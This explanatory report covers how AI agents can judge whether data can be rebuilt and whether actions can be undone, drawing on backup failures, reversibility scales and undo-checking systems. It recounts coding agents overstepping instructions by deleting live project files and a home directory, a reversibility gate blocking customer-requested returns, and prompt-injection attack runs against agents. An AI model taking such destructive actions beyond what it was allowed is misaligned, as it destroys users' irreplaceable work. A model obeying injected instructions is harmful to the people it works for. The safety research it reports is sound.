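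If SCARF finds no use of the data, it removes the data in stages. It first notifies the responsible team and waits for objections, but does not require a reply. Then it blocks all reads and writes, so that any program that still needs the data fails while the data still exists. After another wait, it deletes the data, though many of Meta's systems keep backups for a time. SCARF also works out the order of deletion. Code that uses a table must be deleted before the table, or it may write new data that somebody has to clean up.

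In the year before these posts appeared, SCARF removed petabytes of data belonging to 12.8 million data types in 21 storage systems. Over five years, it deleted more than 100 million lines of code. In one of Meta's largest codebases, it removed nearly 50% more dead code by analysing the whole dependency graph instead of one piece of code at a time, partly because this exposed groups of programs that used only each other.

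Meta gives no error rate for SCARF. Its engineers often find that SCARF has marked unused data as in use, and only rarely the reverse. Some wrong deletions of code have reached production, typically because a program called the code in a way that SCARF's map did not cover.

Like the logs, a period of blocked access can miss infrequent uses. Meta does not say how long its block lasts, but a 30-day block would miss a quarterly job two times in three. Meta partly accepts this risk because it thinks that when a feature is needed only every few years, writing a new one is usually better than maintaining the old code. That reasoning works for code, which engineers can write again, but not for the rental firm's scanned contracts. If no customer disputed a charge for a few months and no script mentioned the scans, the scans could pass all of SCARF's tests for deletion.

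An agent with an hour to reduce a storage bill can't collect months of evidence. It can read the logs its platform already keeps, or block access to a resource and postpone deleting it.

### Resolving a name before rating it

A rating is useful only if the agent knows which resource a name refers to. In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds from a live project for analysing historical stock-options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to make and test its repairs on copies without changing the live environment. Ten of the eleven tasks went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project used for testing.

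*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what went wrong. An existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote one to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions. On Windows, a junction looks like an ordinary folder but only points to another folder. A script that deletes a folder and everything inside it opens each subfolder in turn. When it reaches a junction, it can remove the pointer, which leaves the other folder untouched, or follow the pointer and delete the files in that folder. The agent's script followed the pointers and deleted files that belonged to the live project.

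The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 were files in the old mirror. The script also damaged the project's local git history. InternetUA reports that git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents to restore them, and that the developer admitted having no current copy in a remote repository. The script had already finished when the agent told the developer that it had broken something.

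All these figures come from the developer, and Antipov found no independent confirmation of the scale of the loss. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the developer's post has since disappeared from Reddit. The mechanism is plausible, because deletion scripts that follow links are a long-standing hazard.

To avoid this, an agent has to resolve each path to its real location and check that the location is inside the folder being deleted. When it meets a junction, it should remove the junction itself without following it. A trial run that listed the real location of every target would have shown that 87% of them were outside the mirror. A hard link, by contrast, gives one file a second name. Deleting one name leaves the file available under the other, but overwriting the file through either name changes it for both.

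Other names can mislead in the same way. Docker's *Coding agent horror stories* describes a case in which Claude Code had created a folder named "~" by mistake and later tried to delete it. The command line replaced the tilde with the user's home directory, so the delete command targeted that directory instead. The same problem can occur in cloud systems and databases, where a setting called `STAGING_DB` may contain the address of the production database because somebody copied it over during an outage and forgot to change it back. An agent that goes by the setting's name would treat the production database as disposable, so agents have to look up the address and rate the database they find there.

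## Working out whether a resource can be rebuilt

A dependency map shows who would be harmed if a resource disappeared, but not whether anyone could rebuild it. To find out, an agent has to trace the resource back to what it came from. Engineers call a record of the inputs and process that produced a piece of data its *data lineage*.

### What lineage records contain

*PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines a general format for such records from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. The documentation of prov, a software library that implements the format, lists three basic elements. An *entity* is a thing such as a file or dataset, an *activity* is something that acts on entities, such as running a program, and an *agent* is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears responsibility. A record for the rental firm's March sales report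 would show that a run of the sales script used the bookings table and generated the report, and could include the name of the employee who started the run.

An entity has "some fixed aspects", so the bookings table as it stood on 1 April and the same table today can be recorded as separate entities. The March report was generated from the 1 April version, and the live database has changed since.

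PROV lets its users decide when to make a record and how detailed to make it. A record can cover a whole database or a single sentence. A program can write it during the work, or a person can reconstruct it years later. OpenLineage, a newer open standard for data-processing software, is narrower and more automatic. A tool that runs scheduled jobs sends one event when a job starts and another when it finishes or fails. The events identify the job, the run, and the datasets it read and wrote, usually whole tables or files. Optional fields can add the columns used, the code or its location, and the version of each dataset. If the rental firm's scheduler sent these events, an agent could find the sales report's script and source table in seconds.

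Neither format requires anyone to keep the inputs or the code, so a lineage record can remain after everything it lists has been deleted. Automatic records also miss manual work, such as a clerk scanning a contract, because no scheduler sends an event for it. If an agent finds no lineage for a resource, it should assume that nobody knows how to remake it.

### The rebuild test

Suppose a resource is gone, along with everything else that the same action would destroy. If a usable copy remains, the owner can restore it. If not, the owner can rebuild the resource only if four conditions hold:

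1. Every input survives, or itself passes this test.
2. The code and settings survive, along with any software they need.
3. Running the process again gives an equivalent result, meaning one that is good enough for everything people use the original for.
4. The owner accepts the total cost and time, including those of rebuilding any missing inputs.

If staff can rebuild the missing inputs at the same time as each other, the total time is:

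longest rebuild time among the inputs + time to run the process

The costs of rebuilding the inputs, by contrast, all add up.

The chain of inputs needed to rebuild a resource has to end at something that exists. The rental firm can restore its live database from the nightly backup, and it can make a new backup from the live database. An agent that justified each deletion by pointing to the other resource would conclude that it could delete both. To avoid this circular reasoning, the agent has to remove everything it plans to delete from its list of resources that will remain before it tests what can be rebuilt.

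The sales report can be rebuilt for most purposes, because the script and the bookings still exist. If each month takes five minutes to compute, three years of reports take three hours. If the live database has also failed, the firm must restore it first. That takes another six hours if the firm meets its recovery time objective, for a total of nine.

Establishing that a rebuilt resource is equivalent to the original is harder. Suppose a customer got a refund in May for a rental in March. The script would now compute a lower March total than the one the firm gave its tax office in April. The new figure may suit a manager comparing months, but it isn't evidence of what the firm reported, so the filed version needs its own backup.

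The cache can clearly be rebuilt. Customers want to know which cars are free now, so a refilled cache is at least as good as an old copy.

The scanned contracts fail the first condition because the firm shredded the paper, though it still has the scanner. If the firm sends its insurer a batch of scans every 90 days, the insurer may have some copies. The agent would have to ask whether the insurer keeps them, and contracts signed since the last batch would still be missing.

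No process can regenerate a signed document or a recorded observation, such as a photograph of a crash, because nobody can repeat the event it records. Such data needs an independent copy, one that would survive whatever destroyed the original. Human work usually needs one too, although people can sometimes redo it with extra effort.

A Swedish television production shows how serious the consequences can be. In October 2026, the broadcaster TV4 postponed the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its planned premiere on 22 November, because the finished edit was gone. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, blamed an AI agent that the production company, Mastiff, had given access to its server (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). TV4 confirmed a technical breakdown but said it did not know of any AI involvement (Örn, 2026,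 *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*).

TV4 then investigated and found that human error had caused the deletion and no AI was involved. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, also blamed a failed backup, Priestley (2026) reported on 19 October in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. TV4 has a reputation to protect, but its account comes from a named executive and an investigation, while the rival account is anonymous. The incident is therefore poor evidence about AI agents.

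The accounts agree that the edit is lost. The raw footage survives, so the editors can cut the season again, but it will not be ready until 2027. Örn puts the loss at many hundreds of days' work. An agent that checked only whether the inputs existed would have classed the edit as replaceable. The edit fails the fourth condition because the new version will come too late for the premiere.

### Why one check per resource is not enough

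A set of resources can be irreplaceable, just as a single resource can. If a firm has only two copies of a file, it can recover from losing either one, but not both. Once an agent deletes one copy, the other becomes irreplaceable, even though it hasn't changed.

Suppose the agent that is cutting the rental firm's storage bill lists every resource in the morning, with the other copies of each. It then works through the list, checking one resource at a time:

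| Step | What the agent deletes | Reason, from the morning's list | What remains of the bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staging copy | Developers can refresh it from the live database | Live database and 30 nightly backups |
| 2 | Nightly backups | The live database has all the current data | Live database |
| 3 | Live database, to recreate it on a cheaper server | The nightly backup can restore it | Nothing |

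Each reason was true in the morning. If the agent had updated its list after step 2, the check before step 3 would have failed.

A fatal set can include resources that are not copies of each other. The rental firm could recover from losing either its encryption key or its live database, but not both, because it cannot read the backups without the key. An agent looking for duplicate files would miss this pair, so the agent has to test whether the firm could still recover everything it needs, including resources the agent has not touched.

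An agent needs to test only one set of resources, made up of everything it has already deleted during the task and everything it still plans to delete. If the firm could recover from losing that whole set, it could also recover if the agent stopped halfway, because more would be left. The agent cannot test every combination in advance, since eight resources form 255 possible sets (2⁸ − 1) and forty form more than a trillion. When several agents work at once, the platform has to keep one shared list of their deletions. Otherwise, two agents could each delete one copy of the same resource, believing the other copy was safe.

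A plan can pass this test and still leave the firm with no margin. Suppose each of two copies has a 2% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is:

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500

When an agent deletes one copy, the chance of losing the data rises fiftyfold, to 1 in 50. The owner should therefore set a minimum number of independent copies for data that cannot be rebuilt, and the agent should not go below that number.

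Copies can also disappear without anybody deciding to delete them. The rental firm keeps each nightly backup for 30 days. If an agent wrongly removes a customer's bookings from the live database and nobody notices for 31 days, the last backup that contained them will have expired.

### Why a listed backup may not work

On 31 January 2017, GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, had four ways to recover the database behind its website. That evening, an engineer was trying to repair the standby, a second server that kept a running copy of the database. The repair required an empty data directory on the standby, but the engineer ran the delete command on the live server by mistake and stopped it a second or two later. GitLab (2017) reported the next day that only 4.5 GB of about 300 GB remained.

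GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains what had happened to each recovery method. The standby was no use because an engineer had already wiped it as part of the repair. A daily job was supposed to export the database to Amazon's cloud storage, but the storage was empty. The export program was for version 9.2 of the database software and GitLab was running 9.6, so the job stopped with an error. The job emailed warnings, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication. GitLab's cloud provider offered disk snapshots, but staff had not turned them on for the database servers because they assumed the other methods were enough.

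The remaining method was a daily snapshot that GitLab used to fill its staging environment, and the latest was almost 24 hours old. By luck, an engineer had taken another about six hours before the deletion, for an unrelated test. GitLab restored that copy and lost everything its users had added to the database since. It estimated the loss at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

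The snapshot was also slow to restore and incomplete. Copying the data from the cheap disks used for staging took around 18 hours. The staging process strips out webhooks, which are automatic messages to other programs, so engineers had to recover those separately. The projects' code survived because GitLab stored it elsewhere. The company used that code to recreate basic versions of the lost projects, without their issues and merge requests (the discussions of bugs and proposed changes).

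All these facts come from GitLab, but they are embarrassing enough to be credible, and thousands of people watched the recovery on a live stream. GitLab said it had not tested restores regularly because nobody was responsible for doing so. An agent reading a list of GitLab's recovery methods that afternoon could reasonably have concluded that the database was safe.

Other backups work but are lost in the same event as the original. On 26 September 2025, a fire at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon stopped 709 government systems. A year later, the country's audit board found that 237 of them had kept their data and backups in the same computer room and lost both, according to Kim Hae-sol (2026) in the *Herald Business*. Only 54 of the 709 had a disaster recovery system, and only seven of those recovery systems helped in the recovery.

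The agency that ran the centre had said it was backing up data remotely at another centre, in Gongju. But figures from a lawmaker's office showed that this covered only 352 systems, as The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reported.

G-Drive, where civil servants kept their working documents, had no backup. The fire destroyed 858 terabytes of files belonging to 125,000 active users, according to The Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery* (2025). An interior ministry official described G-Drive as "large-capacity, low-performance storage" and said other systems did have backups. The newspaper had earlier reported that this type of storage made an outside backup impossible. The auditors found that the agency had left G-Drive out of its backups because the data was bulky and unstructured, which sounds more like a choice than a technical limit.

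The ministry believes that final government reports survive in a separate approval system called Onnara. Even if they do, drafts and working notes that officials kept only on G-Drive are gone. Like the rental firm's scanned contracts, these files took up a lot of space and could not be recreated, and losing them would not have immediately stopped any service.

The government has since drawn up new recovery tiers. Under the plan set out by South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee (2026) in *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향*, even the lowest tier gets a backup at a remote site. The committee also distinguishes backups from disaster recovery systems and requires organisations that have the latter to keep separate backups. It counts all 709 systems as fully restored by 30 December, 95 days after the fire. That total appears to include G-Drive, so a "restored" system may be running again without its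 old data.

Copies in different places can also share a failure domain. If one copy is in Daejeon and another is in Gongju, a fire in either city would leave one intact, but an agent with an administrator's password for both sites could delete both with one script. At PocketOS, the backups that Crane could see became unavailable through the same call that deleted the volume. A standby that copies every change from the live database will copy a deletion too, often within seconds.

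Even a small risk of losing both copies together can outweigh the risk of losing them independently. Suppose the two copies in the earlier calculation also have a 0.5% chance each year of being lost together, to a fire or a faulty script. The chance of losing both rises more than 13-fold, from 0.04% to about 0.54%. A third copy in the same failure domain would hardly reduce that figure, but moving one of the existing copies out of it would remove most of the risk.

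### The evidence an agent should require

An agent should class a resource as replaceable only if it has good evidence on each of these points:

| Point to establish | Weak evidence | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| A copy or a full set of inputs exists | A backup schedule or a lineage record | The agent has found the copy, or every input and the code, today |
| It would survive the planned actions | It is on another disk or in another city | None of the planned actions can reach it, and the agent's own credentials cannot delete it |
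| It will last long enough | It exists now | It expires well after the owner would notice the loss |
| Somebody can use it | The files are encrypted and stored | A named person has the keys and permissions, stored outside the failure domain |
| Restoring or rebuilding works | The last job reported success | A dated trial, with the time it took |
| The result is equivalent | The file has the right name and size | A comparison with the original, covering every use the owner has listed |
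| The cost is acceptable | The resource is in a low tier | The owner has agreed to the cost and delay |

Agents can often produce some of this evidence themselves. An agent could restore last night's backup to a temporary database, record how long the restore took, count the bookings and compare a few hundred with the live ones. The live database is unaffected, and the firm pays only for the temporary server. The restore must not rely on anything in the live system, such as a key stored on the same machine, because that would also be gone in a real loss.

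Checking a random sample usually reveals widespread damage but can easily miss a few bad files. Suppose the rental firm copies its scanned contracts to another provider, and 1% of the copies are unreadable. An agent that opened 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad file (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If only one file in 10,000 were bad, a sample of the same size would miss it 97% of the time. To find it, the agent would have to compare every copy with its original using checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. Matching checksums show that the copies are identical to the originals, but not that the original scans were legible.

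Whole systems are harder to test, because a realistic exercise interrupts the service. The South Korean committee cites Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, which cuts the power to its own headquarters without warning and then practises recovering. The committee wants government bodies with disaster recovery systems to hold realistic exercises at least once a year. An agent cannot run such an exercise itself, but it can look up when the last one took place and whether it covered a loss as large as the one the agent might cause.

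Finding out whether a resource can be rebuilt sometimes costs more than deleting it would save. Cloud storage commonly costs two or three cents per gigabyte a month, so the rental firm pays about a dollar a month to keep its unlabelled 40-gigabyte folder. An hour of an employee's time spent tracing where the folder came from would cost more than a year of storage, so the agent should leave the folder where it is unless somebody already knows its origin.

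## Classifying actions by whether they can be undone

Even when an agent knows what a resource is worth and whether anyone could rebuild it, it still has to judge whether its next action can be undone. Renaming the rental firm's scanned contracts and deleting them both change an irreplaceable resource, but the agent can reverse the renaming by putting the old names back.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) starts from a definition in classical planning, the branch of AI in which programs search for a sequence of actions that leads from one state of the world to another. An action that turns state *s* into state *s′* is reversible if some sequence of further actions turns *s′* back into *s*. For the renamed contracts, that sequence changes each contract's name back to the original.

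The definition is precise, but it requires only that a sequence exists. Typing the right characters would recreate any deleted text file, but nobody can do that without a copy to work from. The definition also leaves out who has permission to carry out the sequence, how much time or money it takes, and who saw the changed state in the meantime.

A yes-or-no answer is also too coarse for the many business actions that can't be exactly undone but have an accepted remedy. If an agent charges a customer's card twice, the firm can refund one payment. This is *compensation*, a later action that makes up for an effect without restoring the exact earlier state. Both charges stay on the customer's statement, and the customer may have been overdrawn until the refund arrived. Calling the charge reversible would ignore these effects, but it doesn't belong in the same category as shredding the contracts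 either. Several researchers have therefore proposed scales with more than two grades.

### The hints in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A program called a server offers a list of tools, and the agent's application, called the client, calls them. Model Context Protocol (2026), a March post on the project's blog, describes four optional hints that a server's author can attach to each tool:

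| Hint | Question it answers | Answer if the hint is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| Destructive | Can its changes destroy something, rather than only add to it? | Yes |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| Open-world | Does it deal with outside people or systems? | Yes |

Under these defaults, a client should assume that an unlabelled tool might destroy data and contact outsiders. But many servers provide no hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

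Clients mostly use the hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. They might skip the question for a read-only tool and show a warning for a destructive one. If a malicious or careless author labels a tool read-only when it deletes files, the client might run it without asking. The specification therefore requires clients to distrust hints unless they trust the server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, forbids using hints from an untrusted server to make any decision about a tool. A client that follows this rule falls back on the cautious defaults, so it asks about every tool on that server. But according to the March post, most clients trust a server because the user installed it, so a falsely labelled tool would often run without confirmation.

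Accurate hints still don't show whether an action can be undone. Posting a password on a public page can't be undone, but it only adds something, so the tool may correctly be labelled "not destructive". Overwriting a file is destructive but easy to undo if a copy exists. Each hint also applies to a whole tool, so a tool that runs any database command has the same label whether it counts the bookings or deletes them all. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) mentions a proposal for a `reversibleHint`, which would mark tools whose effects can be undone. As this is a yes-or-no label, neither value would fit the refunded payment well.

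### Reversibility Classes

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 17 November 2026) proposes a scale of five classes. The examples in the last column come from the rental firm.

| Class | Criterion | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside the agent | Act | Reading the list of free cars |
| R1, restorable | The agent's side can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | Editing a private price list after saving a copy |
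| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Charging a card, if a refund costs a small fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Shutting down a branch's booking terminal |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act without explicit authorisation | Deleting the scanned contracts, or emailing the customer list to an outsider |

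An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three requirements:

1. Somebody has recorded the earlier state in full.
2. The party the agent acts for can write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may satisfy the first requirement but not the other two. The PocketOS deletion did not meet the second requirement because only Railway could restore the data, so the deletion fits R3. An agent that believed Railway's documentation would have classified the call as R4. Under the suggested policy, the agent should have asked first in either case.

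A call with several effects takes the class of its worst effect. Each tool has a base class for the broadest thing it can do, and rules can lower that class depending on the arguments the agent supplies. For example, a call that only previews a file edit can drop to R0. The software applies the first matching rule, or keeps the base class if none matches.

Waghmare and Sufi advise writing each rule to recognise a specific safe form of call, because a check for dangerous words can miss unsafe calls. For example, a database command that begins with `SELECT` normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data. A tool with neither a record nor hints from a trusted server goes into R4.

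An organisation can also lower a class by having its software save the earlier state before each call. If the software can't confirm that it has saved a copy, the original class applies. A saved copy never lowers the class of a disclosure, because outsiders still know what they have read. The classifier only checks that these arrangements are on record, so the organisation has to make the copies and test that they work.

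R3 covers both actions that need outside help to reverse and all changes to access, credentials, availability or physical objects, even those the agent could reverse itself in a second. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the class combines these. An agent that finds only "R3" in a record cannot tell whether recovery would take seconds or a month.

### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. They put 333 of the tools in R0, 115 in R4, and the other 88 in the three classes between them. To compare the registry with MCP's hints, they converted the hints into classes. Read-only tools became R0, and any other open-world tools became R4. The remaining tools became R3 if they were destructive and R1 if not.

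They could compare the two labels for 481 tools, and the labels differed for 118, about a quarter. The hints gave the higher class 85 times and the lower class 33 times. No combination of hints produces R2, so all 13 compensable tools in the comparison were mismatches. For 20 tools, a client relying on hints would have skipped a question that the registry requires. Ten of these had a read-only hint but an R4 label in the registry. For another 41, the client would have asked when the registry did not require it.

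These differences do not show which label is right. The researchers drafted the registry with AI assistance and still describe its entries as drafts. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. The ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six. The check was not independent, because Sufi co-wrote the registry and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. The AI proposed R0 for one tool that searches a web page, even though the tool has an option to write the results to a file.

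The disagreements were mostly in the middle of the scale. Sufi agreed with 28 of the 34 labels in R0 and 30 of the 34 in R4, but with only one of the 31 in R1, and moved the other 30 to higher classes. R1 is the highest class in which the suggested policy lets an agent act without asking, so if a tool is wrongly placed there, the agent won't ask when it should. Because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool, it understates the overall match across the registry. Weighting each class by its size would raise the match from 51% to about 74%.

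The software follows its rules reliably, giving the expected class in all 738 rule checks. But the researchers derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks can't show that the rules are right.

Waghmare and Sufi also took 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted how often their system would have paused for approval. In 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have paused 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a rule requiring approval before every write. Sorting actions into five classes therefore did not reduce interruptions.

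In other runs, attackers had planted instructions in material the agent read. The researchers could identify the action that carried out the attack in 29 of these runs. Their system would have stopped all 29, and the simple rule 18. Their system would have caught the other 11 through a separate safeguard, which treats opening a web page as a possible leak once the agent has read data. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reading, their system would also have stopped only 18.

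### When undoing an action erases somebody else's work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undo methods work when somebody else has made changes in the meantime. In the first test, an agent edited a text file, and then a colleague, simulated by the test program, edited it too. The researchers tried three ways to remove the agent's edit:

| Colleague's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore it only if the file is unchanged since the agent's edit | Merge the versions |
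|---|---|---|---|
| None | Earlier text restored | Earlier text restored | Earlier text restored |
| In another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | No action, colleague's work kept | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| On the same line | Colleague's work erased | No action, colleague's work kept | No action, colleague's work kept |

The merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. If the two edits overlap, a human decides. The researchers tried four versions of the file and got the same results with each.

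The second test used git, in which developers save their work as a series of commits. The registry's documented way to undo a commit is to move the branch back by one commit. This works only while the agent's commit is the latest. In the test, a colleague had added another commit, so the undo command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The colleague's work was not lost, because the file was still on disk.

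The same command also failed, less obviously, during a merge of two branches. It restored the files and the branch but lost git's record that a merge was in progress. The registry listed the commit tool as R1 but included neither condition.

In a third test, the agent created a database table and a colleague added a row to it. The obvious way to undo the agent's action was to delete the table, which also deleted the colleague's row and returned the database to its exact original state. The undo fully met the planning definition, and a program that only compared the states before and after would have reported success.

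Another database test used a safer method. The researchers saved the old value of a row before the agent changed it, then wrote an undo command that would run only if the row still held the agent's value. The command restored the old value without affecting a colleague's change to a different row, and did nothing if the colleague had changed the same row. To undo its work this way, an agent has to record the state it found and the state it left, then check whether the current state still matches the one it left. The tests did not cover a colleague making a change while the undo was running.

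The result sometimes also depended on the software. The researchers typed text into a web page, closed the tab without saving and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox brought back text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three recovered text from a rich-text editor, the kind with formatting buttons. Any single label for "close tab" would therefore be wrong in some of these cases. The researchers chose these tests to probe particular claims and ran each on only a few examples, so the results show that undo methods can fail in these ways but not how often.

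### POLAR and the search for an undo sequence

POLAR, the system that Kang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, looks for an undo sequence before the agent acts. It relies on a person to record how each tool's effects might be undone, using five tiers:

| Tier | What the record states | Score |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool exactly reverses the action | Confidence |
| T2 | The action can undo its own effect while a stated condition holds | Confidence, or 0 if the condition fails |
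| T3 | Another tool compensates for the action, at a cost | Confidence × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | The action uses up something nobody can replace | 0 |
| T5 | The action has an effect outside the system, such as sending an email | 0 |

The person writing the records sets confidence and loss, each as a number between 0 and 1. POLAR works backwards from the last planned call, looking for a way to undo each call and checking any conditions against the system's current data. A complete undo sequence gets the score of its weakest step. The version Kang and colleagues tested blocked the agent if that score was below 0.80 or if POLAR found no complete sequence.

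Suppose a customer of the rental firm asks for a larger car and a child seat. The agent plans three calls, with invented confidence and loss values:

1. It reserves the larger car. Another tool releases the car again, which exactly reverses the reservation, so the score is 1.00.
2. It adds the child seat. The agent can remove the seat until the customer collects the car, so the score is 0.99.
3. It charges the customer's card 80 dollars. The firm can refund the money for a fee. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, the score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855.

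The undo sequence is to refund the payment, remove the seat and release the car. Its score is the lowest of the three steps' scores, 0.855, so POLAR allows the plan. If whoever wrote the records had set the loss at 0.20, the refund would score 0.76 and POLAR would block the plan. POLAR would also block the plan if the agent added a fourth call to email the customer a confirmation. Nobody can unsend an email, so the score would fall to zero, even though the customer would probably want the email.

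Scoring a plan by its weakest step prevents several safe steps from outweighing a dangerous one. But it also keeps small losses from adding up, so a plan to charge twenty cards would still score 0.855. POLAR calculates a total loss, but uses it only to choose among undo sequences that have already passed.

The scores are also coarser than they look, taking only four values across 979 approved plans: 1.000, 0.990, 0.855 and 0.810. POLAR does not run the undo sequence or simulate the state after the agent's action, so it could give a high score to git's "back by one commit" if someone had recorded it as an exact inverse.

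Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with six models in three domains. They ran each combination 150 times with POLAR and 150 times without. The table gives the change in average reward, which measures success at the task on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Domain | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Nemotron-9B | Gemini Flash-Lite | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
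| Airline | +0.111 | +0.182 | +0.110 | +0.109 | −0.073 | −0.119 |
| Retail | −0.100 | +0.029 | −0.033 | −0.026 | −0.242 | −0.209 |
| Telecom | +0.038 | +0.053 | −0.053 | 0.000 | +0.020 | −0.060 |

Reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B, which did best on airline and retail tasks without POLAR, did worse on both with it. In retail, POLAR most often blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, because its records list them as T5. Customers may well have asked for these actions, which would explain the lower reward.

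The gains on airline tasks are weak evidence that the search itself helps. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-8B, Kang and colleagues allowed POLAR to use only T1 records. The airline records contain none, so POLAR refused almost every change the agent proposed. Reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 when POLAR could use all its undo records. A weak model may make so many wrong changes that blocking nearly all of them improves its results.

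Reward also does not measure how much harm POLAR prevented. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked decisions as harmful or harmless, so the study can't show how many of the blocks were justified.

### Reversibility when the user changes plans

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, had reached a similar scale in April while studying what happens when a user changes the request halfway through a task. They sort actions into four classes, which roughly match the other scales as follows:

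| Effect of the action | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Idempotent | R0 | No record needed |
| Somebody can restore the exact state | Reversible | R1 | T1 or T2 |
| Somebody can compensate at a cost | Compensable | R2 | T3 |
| Recovery needs outside help or great effort | Irreversible, if the cost is prohibitive | R3 | No separate tier |
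| Nobody can recover | Irreversible | R4 | T4 or T5 |

"Idempotent" means something different in MCP, where it describes a call that is safe to repeat. Deleting the same folder twice does no more damage than deleting it once, so a deletion tool can be idempotent. A program that equated MCP's idempotent hint with Zhai and colleagues' class would classify deleting the folder as an action that changes nothing.

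Zhai and colleagues also give creating and deleting a file as an example of exact inverses. Deleting a new file undoes its creation, but recreating a deleted file restores its contents only if a copy was saved.

They summarise an agent's tools with a *reversibility ratio*:

(idempotent tools + reversible tools) ÷ all tools available for the task

Suppose the rental firm's agent has ten tools. Six only read data, two edit private drafts, one charges cards and one sends emails. The ratio of reversible tools to all tools is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. Zhai and colleagues infer from this that in a task of 50 calls, at least ten on average would have effects that are costly or impossible to undo. That is true only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent that looked up 49 bookings and sent one email would make only one such call. A high ratio also doesn't mean the agent is safe, because one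 tool that can delete the scanned contracts hardly lowers it.

Zhai and colleagues tested their ideas on simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event. In each run, the user changed the request just after the agent first took an action it could not exactly undo. For example, after the agent had sent a proposal for an indoor dinner, the user asked for an outdoor barbecue instead.

One method went back to just before the first action that conflicted with the new request, compensated for that action and any later ones, and continued from there. When it ran on DeepSeek-V3, an AI judge gave its results an average score of 3.07 out of 5. Starting from scratch averaged 3.17, a difference that could be due to chance, but it discarded 11.4 completed steps per run, compared with 0.8 for the first method. The first method's average fell from 3.70 when the ratio was 1.0 to 2.92 when it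 was 0.25.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that a better planner cannot remove the consequences of an action the agent has already taken. They suggest giving tools undo commands and delaying irreversible steps as long as possible. The rental firm's agent could finalise the car, dates and price before charging the card, and send the email last. Because the tools were simulated, the experiment did not test whether real undo commands work.

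### Writing down what counts as permanent deletion

All these scales require a person or program to recognise what a command does. Zhong and colleagues found that filters that check only a command's wording do this badly. A model can instead work out the effect of the whole command, but it needs a boundary to judge that effect against. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) reports a November test of how much it helps to state that boundary explicitly. Beno's company builds a product that checks agents' actions in this way.

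The study used "decision models", which estimate the probability that each of a list of statements is true but write no text. The models saw one proposed tool call at a time and compared it with a set of rules. The short version of the rule on permanent deletion defined it in one sentence, as deleting or clearing data instead of moving it to a recoverable trash folder. The longer version added examples and counterexamples like these:

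| Counts as permanent deletion | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Removing any file, even if a comment calls it safe | Moving a file to the trash |
| Emptying a file so that it contains nothing | Replacing its contents, which a separate rule covers |
| Deleting database records, including through a script | A trial run that only lists what a command would delete |
| A deletion hidden in the middle of a longer command | A delete command that somebody merely quotes in a note |

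Beno tested the rules on 1,108 invented tool calls that had played no part in developing them. AI models wrote the calls and labelled them. The main results cover 23 rules for risky actions, including permanent deletion. For Jev 1.14, the model that Beno's company chose for its product, they were:

| Measure | Definition only | With examples and counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Risky properties detected | 89.3% | 98.2% |
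| False alarms per rule | 2.49% | 0.83% |
| Harmless actions with at least one false alarm | 30.6% | 4.8% |

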